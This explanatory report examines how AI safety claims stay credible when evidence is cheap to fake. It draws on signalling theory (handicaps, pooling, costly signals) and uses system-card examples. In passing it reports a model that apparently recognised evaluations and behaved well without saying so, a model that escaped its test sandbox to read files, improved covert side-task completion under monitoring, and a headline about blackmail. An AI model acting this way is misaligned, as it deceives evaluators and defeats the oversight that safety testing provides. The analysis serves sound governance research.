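# Keeping AI safety claims credible when the evidence for them is cheap to fake

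## What a safety claim is, and how biologists think about honest signals

Companies that build advanced AI models publish claims about how safe those models are. Regulators, customers and the public can rarely check these claims, so they rely on the accompanying evidence, which includes test results, written arguments and outside auditors' opinions. Much of this evidence appears in system cards, which developers release with new models to describe what the models can do and how they behaved in testing. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and Mythos has looser ones for vetted users. In that *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not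 intend.

If that judgement were false, the card might look no different to a reader. A developer that had cut corners could print the same sentence, and a model that concealed its aims could produce the same test transcripts. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently clever model might fool its assessments. The wording itself is also weak evidence. The card for the preceding models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, originally described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June. This was an editing slip, but a reader with only the test results would have had trouble deciding which word was right.

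In late July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, still described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. In August the company raised its rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Outside evaluators caught those incidents after Anthropic's own alignment tests had missed them, so they were not part of the evidence the company had produced to support its claim. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raised a related problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), after reading the card for the next models in November. He tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk was still low, but complained that nobody had specified what higher score on the biological tests would have crossed the threshold. A favourable result does little to support a claim if no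 result would have counted against it.

### Kinds of claim, and who could fake them

An *evaluation result* is a measurement of how a model behaves under stated test conditions. For example, the security firm Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI model will read. Using a collection of existing attacks, it found a 1.0% chance that an attacker would succeed within fifteen attempts, against 4.8% for Opus 5. In a separate test of Fable 5.1 on coding tasks, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models succeeded in 9.26% of attempts, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87% on the same forty scenarios. (Every success in the coding tests came through an older model that handles requests the system flags as suspicious.) Customers usually see such results reduced to a phrase. At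 the launch of Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has this structure. Its argument about misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The September system card then amended the argument piece by piece. For example, Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at completing hidden side tasks while monitored, so Anthropic re-examined the claim about covert capabilities and decided that it still held.

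A *capability disclosure* is a published statement of what a model can do, including dangerous things. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but not as able to replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A statement that a model falls short of a threshold is reassuring, and even an admission that it has crossed one can serve as a safety claim, because it suggests that the developer looked hard and reported what it found. Receivers can take either statement as a *marker of safety*, meaning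 anything observable that they treat as evidence of safety.

Most of these claims come from developers, and Anthropic ran most of the September evaluations in-house. Some come from outside evaluators, such as METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, but based its assessment mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic. An outside assessment of this kind still depends partly on the developer's own claims.

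Regulators use safety claims to decide whether to intervene, and customers use them to decide whether to hand over work or data. Rival developers are receivers too, since a company that trusts its competitors to take precautions has less reason to skimp on its own.

Both the developer and the AI model can produce false evidence. The developer may test too little, choose flattering benchmarks or leave out bad results, and its audience is everyone outside the company. The model may behave well because it recognises a test. In that case the developer is the audience, and it may pass the result on to the public in good faith. Anthropic has seen hints of how this could happen. It examined an early version of Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found cases in which the model seemed to treat a conversation as an evaluation, didn't say so, and behaved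 well. The model might have behaved just as well with a real user, but the transcript alone isn't enough to tell.

### The biologists' vocabulary

Biologists have studied a similar problem for much longer, in animals that gain by misleading one another. They define a *signal* as an act or trait that changes what a receiver does and exists because it has this effect. For example, a jay that spots a stalking predator calls loudly. The predator has lost the advantage of surprise and tends to give up, which is why jays call. The alignment section of a system card is a signal in the same sense, since a developer probably wouldn't write one if nobody acted on it.

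A *cue* also informs a receiver, but it exists for some other reason or for none. A bird rustling through dead leaves for food gives away its position and gains nothing by doing so. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. The incident is valuable as evidence because nobody staged it for an audience. Cues can lose this advantage once senders learn which ones receivers watch, because senders then have a reason to stage them.

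An *index* is a signal that a sender without the relevant quality cannot produce, no matter how hard it tries. Stotting is the standard example, or close to one. A Thomson's gazelle that has seen a predator may leap high into the air instead of just running, and a slow or sickly gazelle cannot leap as high. Sarita Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, calls stotting relatively hard to fake and treats fakeability as a matter of degree. On that view, a strict index is at the end of the scale where faking is impossible.

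Tests of ability come close to that end for AI models. ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks in the September card, requires a model to build working attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program checks each attack mechanically and repeats parts of the check with the computer's memory arranged differently each time, so a model cannot pass by reusing a leaked address. A model without the skill fails, so a high score is an index of ability, which here means danger. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the model may lack the skill or may be holding it back. It is hard to see what a matching index of harmlessness would be, since harmlessness depends on what a model will refrain from doing in situations that nobody has tried yet.

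*Cheap talk*, at the opposite end, is a message that takes every sender the same small effort, whether true or false, and commits nobody to anything. A bird in a feeding flock can give the alarm call for a hawk almost as easily when there is no hawk, and then eat what the others leave behind. In AI, an example is a published list of ethical principles. Rosenstock argues that such statements cannot by themselves signal ethical intent, because sincere and insincere companies can publish the same text.

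Cheap talk can sometimes be informative, as a small game that Rosenstock takes from earlier work on signalling shows. A sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who must guess the result without seeing the coin. If both players win whenever the guess is right, they will settle on a code, by reasoning or by trial and error, and the messages will carry complete information even though they take no effort to send. If the sender instead wins whenever the receiver guesses heads, the sender will always send the message for heads, and a receiver who notices this will ignore the messages. A developer that earns money whenever customers believe its model is safe is fairly close to this second situation, except that an unsafe model can also hurt the developer.

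The best-known case of false signalling in nature involves wasps and hoverflies. Wasps sting and have yellow and black bands. Many hoverflies have similar bands but cannot sting, and birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to avoid these flies too. The English naturalist Henry Walter Bates explained such resemblances in the early 1860s, after years of collecting butterflies in the Amazon. Biologists call the wasp the "model" and the hoverfly the "mimic". Because "model" in writing about AI means a trained system such as GPT-6 Astra, this report uses *original* for the genuine case and *imitator* for a sender that shows the marker without the quality behind it. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes what it finds is an original, while one that publishes a card with the same headings after a week of superficial testing is an imitator.

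Resemblance does not prove imitation. Bees and wasps look alike and both sting, and two careful developers may well publish very similar reports. Imitation also does not require an intention to deceive. Hoverflies came to look like wasps because birds ate more of the flies that looked less like wasps, and the better likenesses left more offspring. Training could in principle do something comparable to an AI model, by rewarding behaviour that looks safe to whoever is grading it.

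*Separating* and *pooling* describe outcomes across a whole population of senders. In a separating outcome, senders with the quality send a different signal from senders without it; in a pooling outcome, they all send the same one. If only stinging insects had yellow and black bands, the outcome would be separating. If every harmless fly had them too, the outcome would be pooling, and a bird could not tell from the bands which insects sting.

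Suppose 100 developers each offer one AI model, 80 of the models are safe, and all 80 pass a test. If the 20 unsafe models all fail, the test separates, and a customer can be sure that any model that passes is safe. If the 20 unsafe models all pass, the developers pool, and a passing model has an 80% chance of being safe, the same as before the test. Real cases mostly fall somewhere between. If 5 of the unsafe models pass, 85 models pass in total, and the chance that a passing model is safe is 80 in 85, or about 94%. Biologists would still call such a signal honest, because they use the word for a signal that is right often enough that a receiver does better on average by responding to it than by ignoring it.

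### A warning and an invitation

The wasp example is useful for understanding imitation, but it is a poor guide to how a receiver should respond. A wasp's bands mean "I am dangerous, leave me alone", while a safety claim means "I am safe, rely on me". A bird in doubt is therefore safer believing the signal and flying off, which also protects the hoverflies that mimic wasps, but a customer in doubt about an AI model is safer disbelieving the claim.

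The size of the effect depends on how bad each mistake is. If a sting is nine times as bad for a bird as a meal is good, the bird should avoid banded insects until more than nine in ten of them are hoverflies. If a hospital would lose nine times as much from an unsafe model as it would gain from a safe one, it should rely on models that carry a given marker only while fewer than one in ten of them are unsafe. At the same ratio of harm to benefit, the bird can tolerate many imitators and the hospital very few. As that ratio rises, the bird can tolerate more of them and the hospital fewer.

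Danger is also easier to prove than safety. One sting shows a bird that an insect is dangerous, and one working cyberattack shows that an AI model can carry one out. But a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still behave badly in the next case, particularly if it can tell which cases are tests.

Some species imitate something the receiver wants. Females of certain firefly species copy the mating flashes of another species and eat the males that approach. Some weeds have seeds that resemble crop seeds, so farmers sow them again. These cases are a better analogy for safety claims than the hoverfly is, because the imitator benefits when the receiver comes closer or lets it in.

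### How these ideas reached AI governance

Rosenstock's paper, written at the University of Melbourne in 2023, was an early attempt to apply this theory to AI developers as a whole. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can show others that their technology and working methods are likely to benefit society. She uses "signal" more broadly than biologists do, for any observable output from which somebody might draw a conclusion, including cues. She also lists AI systems among the possible senders, though in 2023 she did not think them independent enough to treat as agents.

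Her central argument is that a signal's meaning depends on who sends it, who receives it and what each stands to gain. Asking whether a company means its commitments is unproductive because nobody can observe intentions. It is more useful to look for signals that would be hard to send if the claim were untrue, or to attach a cost to sending them that honest companies can bear. She treats difficulty and cost as two views of the same thing, and supports this with a mathematical model she published with Cailin O'Connor in 2018. In that model, players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can apologise after cheating. Cooperation can survive false apologies if an apology is either costly or hard to fake, provided the same players keep meeting. That last condition may hold among a handful of large AI companies and the regulators who deal with them year after year, but it is doubtful for a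 small developer that releases one model and disappears.

The paper is a conceptual sketch and contains no data on AI companies, but one of its examples still applies. University teachers used to read a competent essay as a sign that a student had learned the material. ChatGPT let students produce such essays without learning it, so the essays stopped being a reliable sign, even though they looked much the same. Rosenstock sees three possible remedies: policing, assignments that students can't do well without learning something in the process, and students who want to learn. She doubts that policing will work in the long term and thinks redesigning the task is the best hope for companies too.

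The policy researcher Miles Brundage came to the problem from arms control in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay he wrote before the US election of November 2024. He uses "benign" to mean posing no significant danger to third parties. In his view, outsiders should be able to believe three things with high confidence: that the developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe by accident or through poor security; that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate; and that it has no plans to do deliberate harm, with visible warning if that changes. He says this is hard to show because the same AI system can serve harmless and harmful purposes, and because the information that would prove good conduct may expose trade secrets, private data or security measures.

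Brundage thought the problem difficult but not hopeless, because rival states had inspected each other's nuclear weapons sites and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without giving away industrial secrets. His plan included tracking the large-scale computing power that AI development needs, running public trials of verification methods, and rewarding whistleblowers who expose false claims. One of his examples was a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. That laboratory would be an imitator in the sense defined above, with the auditors' honest report as its marker of safety.

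He also observed that no testing before a model's release had come close to the standard he was describing. Outside organisations were already testing some models before release when he wrote, and they still do. But METR noted that its 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.1 was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its own policies. Brundage asked for confidence that a developer's statements are complete and accurate, which would require somebody to do that checking.

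## When cost keeps a signal honest

The checking Brundage wanted is expensive and often impossible, so a receiver may instead look for claims that a dishonest sender wouldn't find worth making. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a signal is believable simply because it burdens the sender. His example was the peacock's long train. A weak male with such a train would probably die young, so a peahen that meets a grown male with one has probably found a healthy mate. Zahavi called these traits handicaps and stated the general rule as the *handicap principle*: "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly". If he was right, a regulator could judge a safety claim by how much the developer had spent on it.

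### Two ideas under one name

Most biologists were unconvinced at first. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, traced the dispute and strongly criticised Zahavi's idea. The first mathematical models of it failed because a female that chose a burdened male passed his burden on to her young along with his good qualities, and soon lost her advantage. Richard Dawkins remarked that on Zahavi's logic evolution should favour males with one leg and one eye. Zahavi answered that the waste was essential, since an animal that squanders resources proves that it has them. The economist Thorstein Veblen had explained the spending habits of the rich in much the same way. To apply this reasoning to animals, Zahavi had to suppose that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste, and he never explained how it operates.

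In 1977 Zahavi also suggested that animals might adjust their signals to their own condition, because the same signal takes more out of a weak animal than a strong one. This second idea has lasted better than his first. He later added that a signal is reliable only when a liar would have to invest more in it than the lie could gain. This version doesn't require waste, or even a large investment. Penn and Számadó's main criticism is that Zahavi and nearly everyone after him treated the two ideas as one.

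The economist Michael Spence had already worked out something close to the second idea, for job applicants. An employer can't see how able applicants are, but can see how much education they have. Spence assumed that employers pay able workers more, and that education takes more money, time and effort for less able people. Able applicants will then study up to a level that the others don't find worth reaching, and employers can rely on the diploma even if the course taught nothing useful. The result depends on education being harder for the less able applicants. Spence wrote that a signal won't distinguish applicants "unless the costs of signalling are negatively correlated with productive capability".

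In 1990, Alan Grafen applied similar reasoning to biology. In his model, males differ in a quality that females can't see, and each male chooses how much to advertise. Advertising lowers a male's chance of survival, and lowers it more if he is in poor condition. Grafen found an *equilibrium*, a state in which nobody would do better by changing only their own behaviour, where better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. He said that Zahavi's main claims were "vindicated". Dawkins revised his opinion, and John Maynard Smith, one of the principle's leading critics, apologised to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society.

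Grafen's result depends on a larger signal reducing a weaker male's chance of survival by a greater proportion. In the version that Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) work through in *A general signalling theory*, a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of the size of his signal. If a male with a quality of 0.7 raises his signal from size 1 to size 2, his chance of survival falls from 0.7 to 0.49, a loss of 30%. For a male with a quality of 0.5, the same increase lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of 50%. If the larger signal brings 60% more matings, the first male is 12% better off and the second 20% worse off, so the weaker male keeps his signal small.

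### What Grafen's model supports

Penn and Számadó accept that this mechanism can work but deny that it has much to do with handicaps. Grafen's equations constrain *marginal* cost, meaning the extra cost of a slightly larger signal, but not the total cost of an honest male's signal. The total was positive in his paper because he separately assumed that the worst male's signal costs nothing, which may be realistic. The males also waste nothing, since each signals at the level that leaves him with the most offspring. Penn and Számadó also point out that Grafen's companion model, which was supposed to deal with the genetics, made male quality a product of the environment, so it never tested the original objection about the burden that sons inherit.

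Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave the argument a general form. A sender asks a receiver for an amount z of some resource, and the receiver would willingly give a sender of that quality the amount ẑ. Let G(z) be the sender's benefit from getting z. Since more is usually better, the sender is tempted to exaggerate. In the simplest case, where gains and losses add up, signalling stays honest if it changes the sender's payoff by

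T(z) = D − G′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½G″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The second term cancels the gain from asking for a little more than ẑ. The third, with ε above zero, makes the sender worse off for asking for either more or less than ẑ. Adding G and T gives G(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)² near the honest request, so the sender does best by asking for exactly ẑ. D is what an honest sender gains or loses by signalling, and it can be positive, negative or zero without changing which request is best. The authors therefore prefer to talk about *trade-offs*, in which a sender can't increase one good thing without losing some of another.

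Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested this on 196 students in Budapest. Some players were senders, of high or low quality, and a sender won 1,200 forints if a receiver handed over a resource. Receivers did well only if they gave it to high-quality senders. In one version of the game, high-quality senders paid 100 forints whichever signal they sent and low-quality senders paid nothing, so Zahavi's rule predicted honesty and the newer models predicted none. In another, high-quality senders received money for either signal, but 200 forints less for the stronger one, while low-quality senders paid 1,500 forints more for the stronger signal than for the weaker one. Zahavi's rule predicted dishonesty there, because honest senders paid nothing. The students were very honest in that version, and across all nine versions the trade-off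 mattered much more than the price honest senders paid. This was a laboratory game for small sums, but it separated two explanations that are hard to tell apart in animals such as peacocks.

Grafen, who defends the handicap principle, replied with Biernaskie and Perry in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018). Their model starts with traits that reflect quality before any animal uses them as signals. For example, stronger birds might fly best with longer tails. If the best length rises steeply with strength, a weak bird that copies a strong one's tail will fly very badly, so strong birds hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises only gently, copying is easy, and strong birds grow more and more exaggerated tails to stand apart. In the model, halving that rate doubles the greatest exaggeration. A signal with almost no cost and a ruinous handicap are therefore two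 ends of one range, and the potential cost of faking keeps both honest.

Számadó and colleagues object that this is no longer Zahavi's principle, and that stressing costs hides the equal importance of benefits. They seem right about Zahavi, who insisted on waste. But the defenders' model is still useful because it explains when honest senders will have to spend a lot. On both views, the amount an honest developer has spent matters less to someone judging a safety claim than the amount a dishonest one would have had to spend to look the same.

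### The condition, with numbers

Let B be the value to a sender of being believed. A marker of safety costs a safe sender Cs and an unsafe sender Cu. The safe sender will show the marker if Cs is no more than B, and the unsafe sender has no reason to show it if Cu is at least B. The marker therefore separates them when

Cs ≤ B ≤ Cu.

*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) similarly argues that people do what they expect to benefit from on balance, so an action proves something about them to an observer only if faking it would have left them worse off.

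Suppose that B is 100 and that the marker consists of rounds of testing by a hostile outside team. Each round costs a safe developer 2, because its model mostly passes. It costs an unsafe developer 5, because that developer has to find a way round each failure before the next round. Twenty rounds cost the unsafe developer 100, which uses up everything it would gain. The safe developer pays 40 and keeps 60. With nineteen rounds the unsafe developer would pay 95 and still come out ahead, so it would imitate. With more than fifty, the safe developer would give up too. (At exactly twenty the unsafe developer has nothing to gain or lose, so a cautious receiver might ask for twenty-one.)

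The safe developer pays B multiplied by the ratio of its unit cost to the unsafe developer's, or 100 × 2/5 = 40. Raising both developers' costs in the same proportion gains nothing. If each round cost twice as much, 4 and 10, ten rounds would be enough and the safe developer would still pay 40. If a round cost both developers 2, both would complete the twenty rounds. The safe developer would still pay 40, but the marker would no longer distinguish it from the unsafe one. If the unsafe developer's costs fell while the safe one's stayed the same, the marker would need more rounds or would stop working.

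Being believed may also be worth different amounts to the two developers. An unsafe developer that expects an accident to drive its customers away within a year might value being believed at only 60. Twelve rounds would then deter it, and the safe developer would spend 24. But an unsafe developer may also gain more from trust, for instance if it can sell a product that proper precautions would have delayed. If being believed is worth 200 to it, deterring it takes forty rounds, and the safe developer spends 80. If the value to the unsafe developer is above 250, no number of rounds will separate the two, because the safe developer will drop out first.

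A marker that doesn't meet the condition can still carry some information. With sixteen rounds, imitation costs an unsafe developer 80. If receivers act on the marker only four times in five, showing it is also worth 80 on average, so some unsafe developers may imitate while others don't. Game theorists call this mixed outcome a hybrid equilibrium. Kane and Zollman's *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (2015) simulated a standard game about honest requests for help and found that evolution led to partly honest signalling far more readily than to handicaps. If anything similar holds among companies, a receiver should expect some unsafe developers to show most markers.

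### Making the liar pay afterwards

A false signal may be hard to produce, or it may harm the sender afterwards. *How online misinformation works* (2025) draws this distinction for human and animal communication. Ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore or shun individuals that often give unreliable signals. Although an alarm call takes very little effort, honest callers keep a valuable audience that unreliable callers lose.

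The same arithmetic works for safety claims. Suppose a developer can publish a claim for nothing and being believed is again worth 100. If a false claim has a 25% chance of being exposed, and exposure brings a penalty of 400, the expected penalty is 100, which cancels the gain from lying. A developer whose claim is true faces no penalty. In general, the penalty has to be at least the value of being believed divided by the chance of detection, so a 5% chance requires a penalty of 2,000. These figures assume that a liar keeps the 100 even when caught. If exposure takes that away as well, a penalty of 300 is enough at the 25% chance.

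Honest developers pay nothing only if they are never wrongly accused. If 2% of them were fined 400 by mistake, honesty would cost 8 on average, still much less than twenty rounds of testing. A more serious problem is that a small company may not have 400 to lose. If it can lose only 200 before going bankrupt, a 25% chance of detection takes away half of what it gains by lying, and the chance would have to reach 50% to deter it. Penalties also do little about a developer that sincerely believes its unsafe model is safe. If they apply only to developers that knew of a danger, they may even discourage developers from looking for one. It is also unclear what would serve as a fine when the AI model itself makes the claim.

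### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie et al., 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI policy. Its case studies cover military AI, governments' promises to build democratic values into AI, and companies' releases of large language models. It uses four kinds of costly signal drawn from research on international relations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the same four by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The paper is about how the United States might convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them, but the definitions also fit companies.

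| Kind | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Only a sender that breaks its word pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Investment in testing facilities |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible cost | Now | The right conduct earns some of it back | Investment in models that people can interpret |

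CSET describes a costly signal as one for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. Strictly, that definition fits only tying hands, though it loosely fits reducible costs too. A sender pays a sunk or instalment cost whether or not it keeps its word, so these costs can satisfy the separation condition only if safe and unsafe senders already differ in what they pay or gain. Tying hands creates that difference by itself, because an honest sender pays nothing.

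The best-known AI example of tying hands is the if-then commitment. As the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes it, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if they aren't ready. By the condition above, this is believable only while the developer would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Suppose a company would lose 150 in reputation by breaking its promise, and the model it is holding back would earn 100. It keeps the promise. If a new model two years later would earn 1,000, the same loss of reputation is no longer enough to deter the company. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem and think it is especially severe for states, because a country that AI had made dominant might stop caring what others thought of it.

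Something like this may have happened already. In *Claude blackmailed its developers. GPT-5.3 helped build itself*, the newsletter writer Nate (2026) listed Anthropic's abandonment of its unilateral safety pledge among the alarming news of early 2026, but argued that AI safety as a whole was more resilient than the headlines suggested. Anthropic went on releasing models through the summer and autumn. Whatever it lost by dropping the pledge was evidently not enough to deter it. Observers also disagree about whether Anthropic had once committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities or had only described its intentions at the time. A promise that vague can't bind anyone, because nobody can establish when a penalty is due. Commitments to test models and publish the results have held up better, perhaps because they are easier to keep.

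CSET's case study of language models examined Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET counted the lost time as an instalment cost and took the delay as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. A careless company would have lost the same customers by waiting, but a company that cared about avoiding a race also got something it wanted. The net cost was therefore probably lower for Anthropic, as a separating signal requires. CSET's inference is reasonable for the people who made that decision at the time, but weaker for the same company years later, with more staff, more investors and stronger competitors. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a sender's character stays fixed, and a signal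 that would be credible under that assumption can fail if the sender changes.

Anthropic held back a model again in April 2026. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, because it judged the model's cybersecurity abilities too dangerous. It gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Anthropic gave up sales, though announcing that a model is too powerful to release is also good advertising, which offsets some of that loss. By September the company was offering a later model, as Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and as Fable 5.1 to others. A receiver could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will delay a release for some months when it sees a serious danger. The episode is weaker evidence of what the company would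 do if the delay had no end in sight.

Some of CSET's other examples have had little chance to work. Continuing verification of AI systems would be an instalment cost, but in February 2026 Patell and Guest still described the technology for it as relatively nascent. A government or company that wanted to send that signal would have had trouble finding the tools to do it.

Reducible costs look more promising. A developer that builds tools for reading a model's internal activity pays at the start. It gets some of the money back if it uses the tools to find faults before customers do, but little if it built them for show and ignores the results. Anthropic has published at least one unflattering result from such a tool: hints that an early version of Mythos 5.1 recognised some tests. However, outsiders can see the tools more easily than they can see whether anybody acts on the results.

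Patell and Guest discuss a simpler version, in which a sender puts assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks a commitment. A developer could back a safety claim the same way. If it deposits 400 for a year and an unsafe developer has a 25% chance of losing the deposit, the deterrent is the same as the fine worked out earlier, but the developer can't avoid the penalty by going bankrupt. A safe developer gets its 400 back and loses only a year's interest, which at 5% is 20, half of what the rounds of testing cost it. Patell and Guest caution that there is little precedent for states using escrow to show restraint, and that the deposit would have to exceed what the sender could gain by breaking its commitment.

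### A large safety budget

Suppose a developer announces that it will spend 60 on safety research this year. A careless rival with the same revenue can spend 60 too, and being believed is worth 100 to either of them. Both come out 40 ahead, so the budgets don't show which developer is careless, even though Zahavi's rule implies that such a large, verifiable sum should be persuasive. Asking for more doesn't help, because spending is worthwhile for both developers only up to 100.

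Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs are poorly suited to showing restraint because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one, so it will always be willing to spend as much and wait for its opportunity. The same problem can arise with AI developers. Suppose being believed is worth 150 to a careless company and 100 to a careful one. If a receiver demands a budget of 120, only the careless company will find it worth spending.

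A small developer will not spend 60 to be believed if being believed is worth only 30 to it, however safe its model is. A big budget is therefore good evidence of size and wealth, as Veblen's luxury goods were, and a receiver that treats it as evidence of care will be unfair to small companies and too trusting of large ones.

A safety research budget may still deserve some weight as evidence. A careful developer uses what its researchers find, and so avoids failures that would have cost it money. Suppose those savings are worth 35, and being seen as careful is worth 100 to either kind of developer. A budget of 100 then costs the careful developer a net 65, while a careless developer that ignores the findings bears the full 100. Any budget between 100 and 135 would separate the two, since the careless developer would gain nothing and the careful one would still find it worthwhile. But outsiders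 don't know these figures. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that commercial actors may think about such costs differently from governments, and a regulator who guessed the 35 wrongly would set the wrong threshold.

The careless company can also relabel existing work as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably helps both safety and sales, and a company could move engineers who already do this into a renamed department. If it would have paid for half of its announced budget of 100 anyway, imitating the careful developer costs it only 50. Deterring it would take an announced budget of 200, which would cost the careful developer 165 after its savings, far more than it gains from being believed.

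The original 60 would deter false claims better as a deposit that the developer loses if somebody shows its claim to be false. If exposure also wiped out the gain of 100, a careless developer would expect to lose money by lying once the chance of exposure passed 62.5%. A developer whose claim was true would get its deposit back.

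## What happens to a signal when imitation becomes cheap

In the examples so far, an unsafe developer spent 5 on each round of hostile testing, because it had to find a way round every failure. AI tools could lower that figure, because they can search for narrow patches that get a system past known attacks, and draft the explanations an assessor asks for, much faster than staff can. A safe developer may save less, because it has fewer failures to explain.

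Some commentators expect easy imitation to make most evidence worthless. They assume that receivers see only the marker of safety, not the quality behind it; that unsafe senders gain from being believed; that this gain now exceeds what it takes to show the marker; and that receivers find this out and give the marker less weight. If all of this is true, the marker stops helping safe senders too, and some of them will stop showing it.

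Receivers almost always see something besides the marker, though. Suppose a hospital knows from experience that 90% of AI models from established companies are safe, compared with 60% of those from new companies. If every developer can fake a test report, the hospital can ignore the reports and still favour established companies. But it can no longer tell which of the new companies' models are safe.

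Not everyone with something to hide gains by hiding it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) distinguishes writing to persuade from writing to inform. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more fully wants suitable people to apply, so easier writing helps both sides. An engineer who reports a fault to the colleagues who must fix it is usually in the same position. When the engineer's company writes for customers, it is trying to persuade them, and it gains by hiding the fault unless an unsafe model would hurt the company more than the sales are worth.

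### How far the marker has to grow

To calculate whether imitation costs less than it gains, we again assume that being believed is worth 100 to either developer and that each round of testing costs the safe one 2.

| Unsafe developer's cost per round | Rounds needed to deter it | Safe developer pays | Safe developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
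| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | Nothing: it drops out |

When the unsafe developer's cost per round of testing falls from 5 to 2.5, deterring it takes twice as many rounds, which doubles the safe developer's total cost. If the unsafe developer's cost per round falls below 2, testing can't separate the two, because any number of rounds that deters the unsafe developer costs the safe one more than 100.

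The table assumes that AI helps only the unsafe developer. If AI cuts both developers' costs in the same proportion, the safe developer still pays 40 in total. If it cuts each cost by 1.5, to 0.5 for the safe developer and 3.5 for the unsafe one, twenty-nine rounds are enough and the safe developer pays 14.5 in total. Cheaper evidence is harmful when it lowers the ratio of the unsafe developer's cost to the safe developer's.

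This arithmetic allows for three results that are easy to confuse. One is *inflation*, where the marker still separates safe developers from unsafe ones but has to be bigger. Receivers are no worse informed, but safe developers have to pay the difference, and some may be unable to. For a small company that values being believed at only 60, the old marker was worth its cost of 40, but the new one isn't worth 80, however safe the company's model is.

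Another outcome is *pooling*, where receivers can no longer learn anything from the marker. It can look like inflation from outside, since both can produce longer reports and higher scores. Telling them apart requires checking whether the marker still predicts anything.

The remaining possibility is a *move to other evidence*. Suppose an alternative test costs the safe developer 10 a unit and the unsafe one 20. Five units deter imitation and cost the safe developer 50. The safe developer had no reason to switch when the original marker cost it 40, but at 80 it would want to switch even if no regulator asked.

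### AI-written job applications

The best evidence on which of these happens comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers around the world apply with a price and a short letter. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the site gave some paying members a tool that wrote a letter for a specific job with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

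Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had engaged with the details of the job, and marked down letters that a worker had copied from an earlier application. Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because each extra point made the workers they hired 1.7 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers who spent longer on a letter got higher scores, though on average they took only a minute and a half to read the post and apply.

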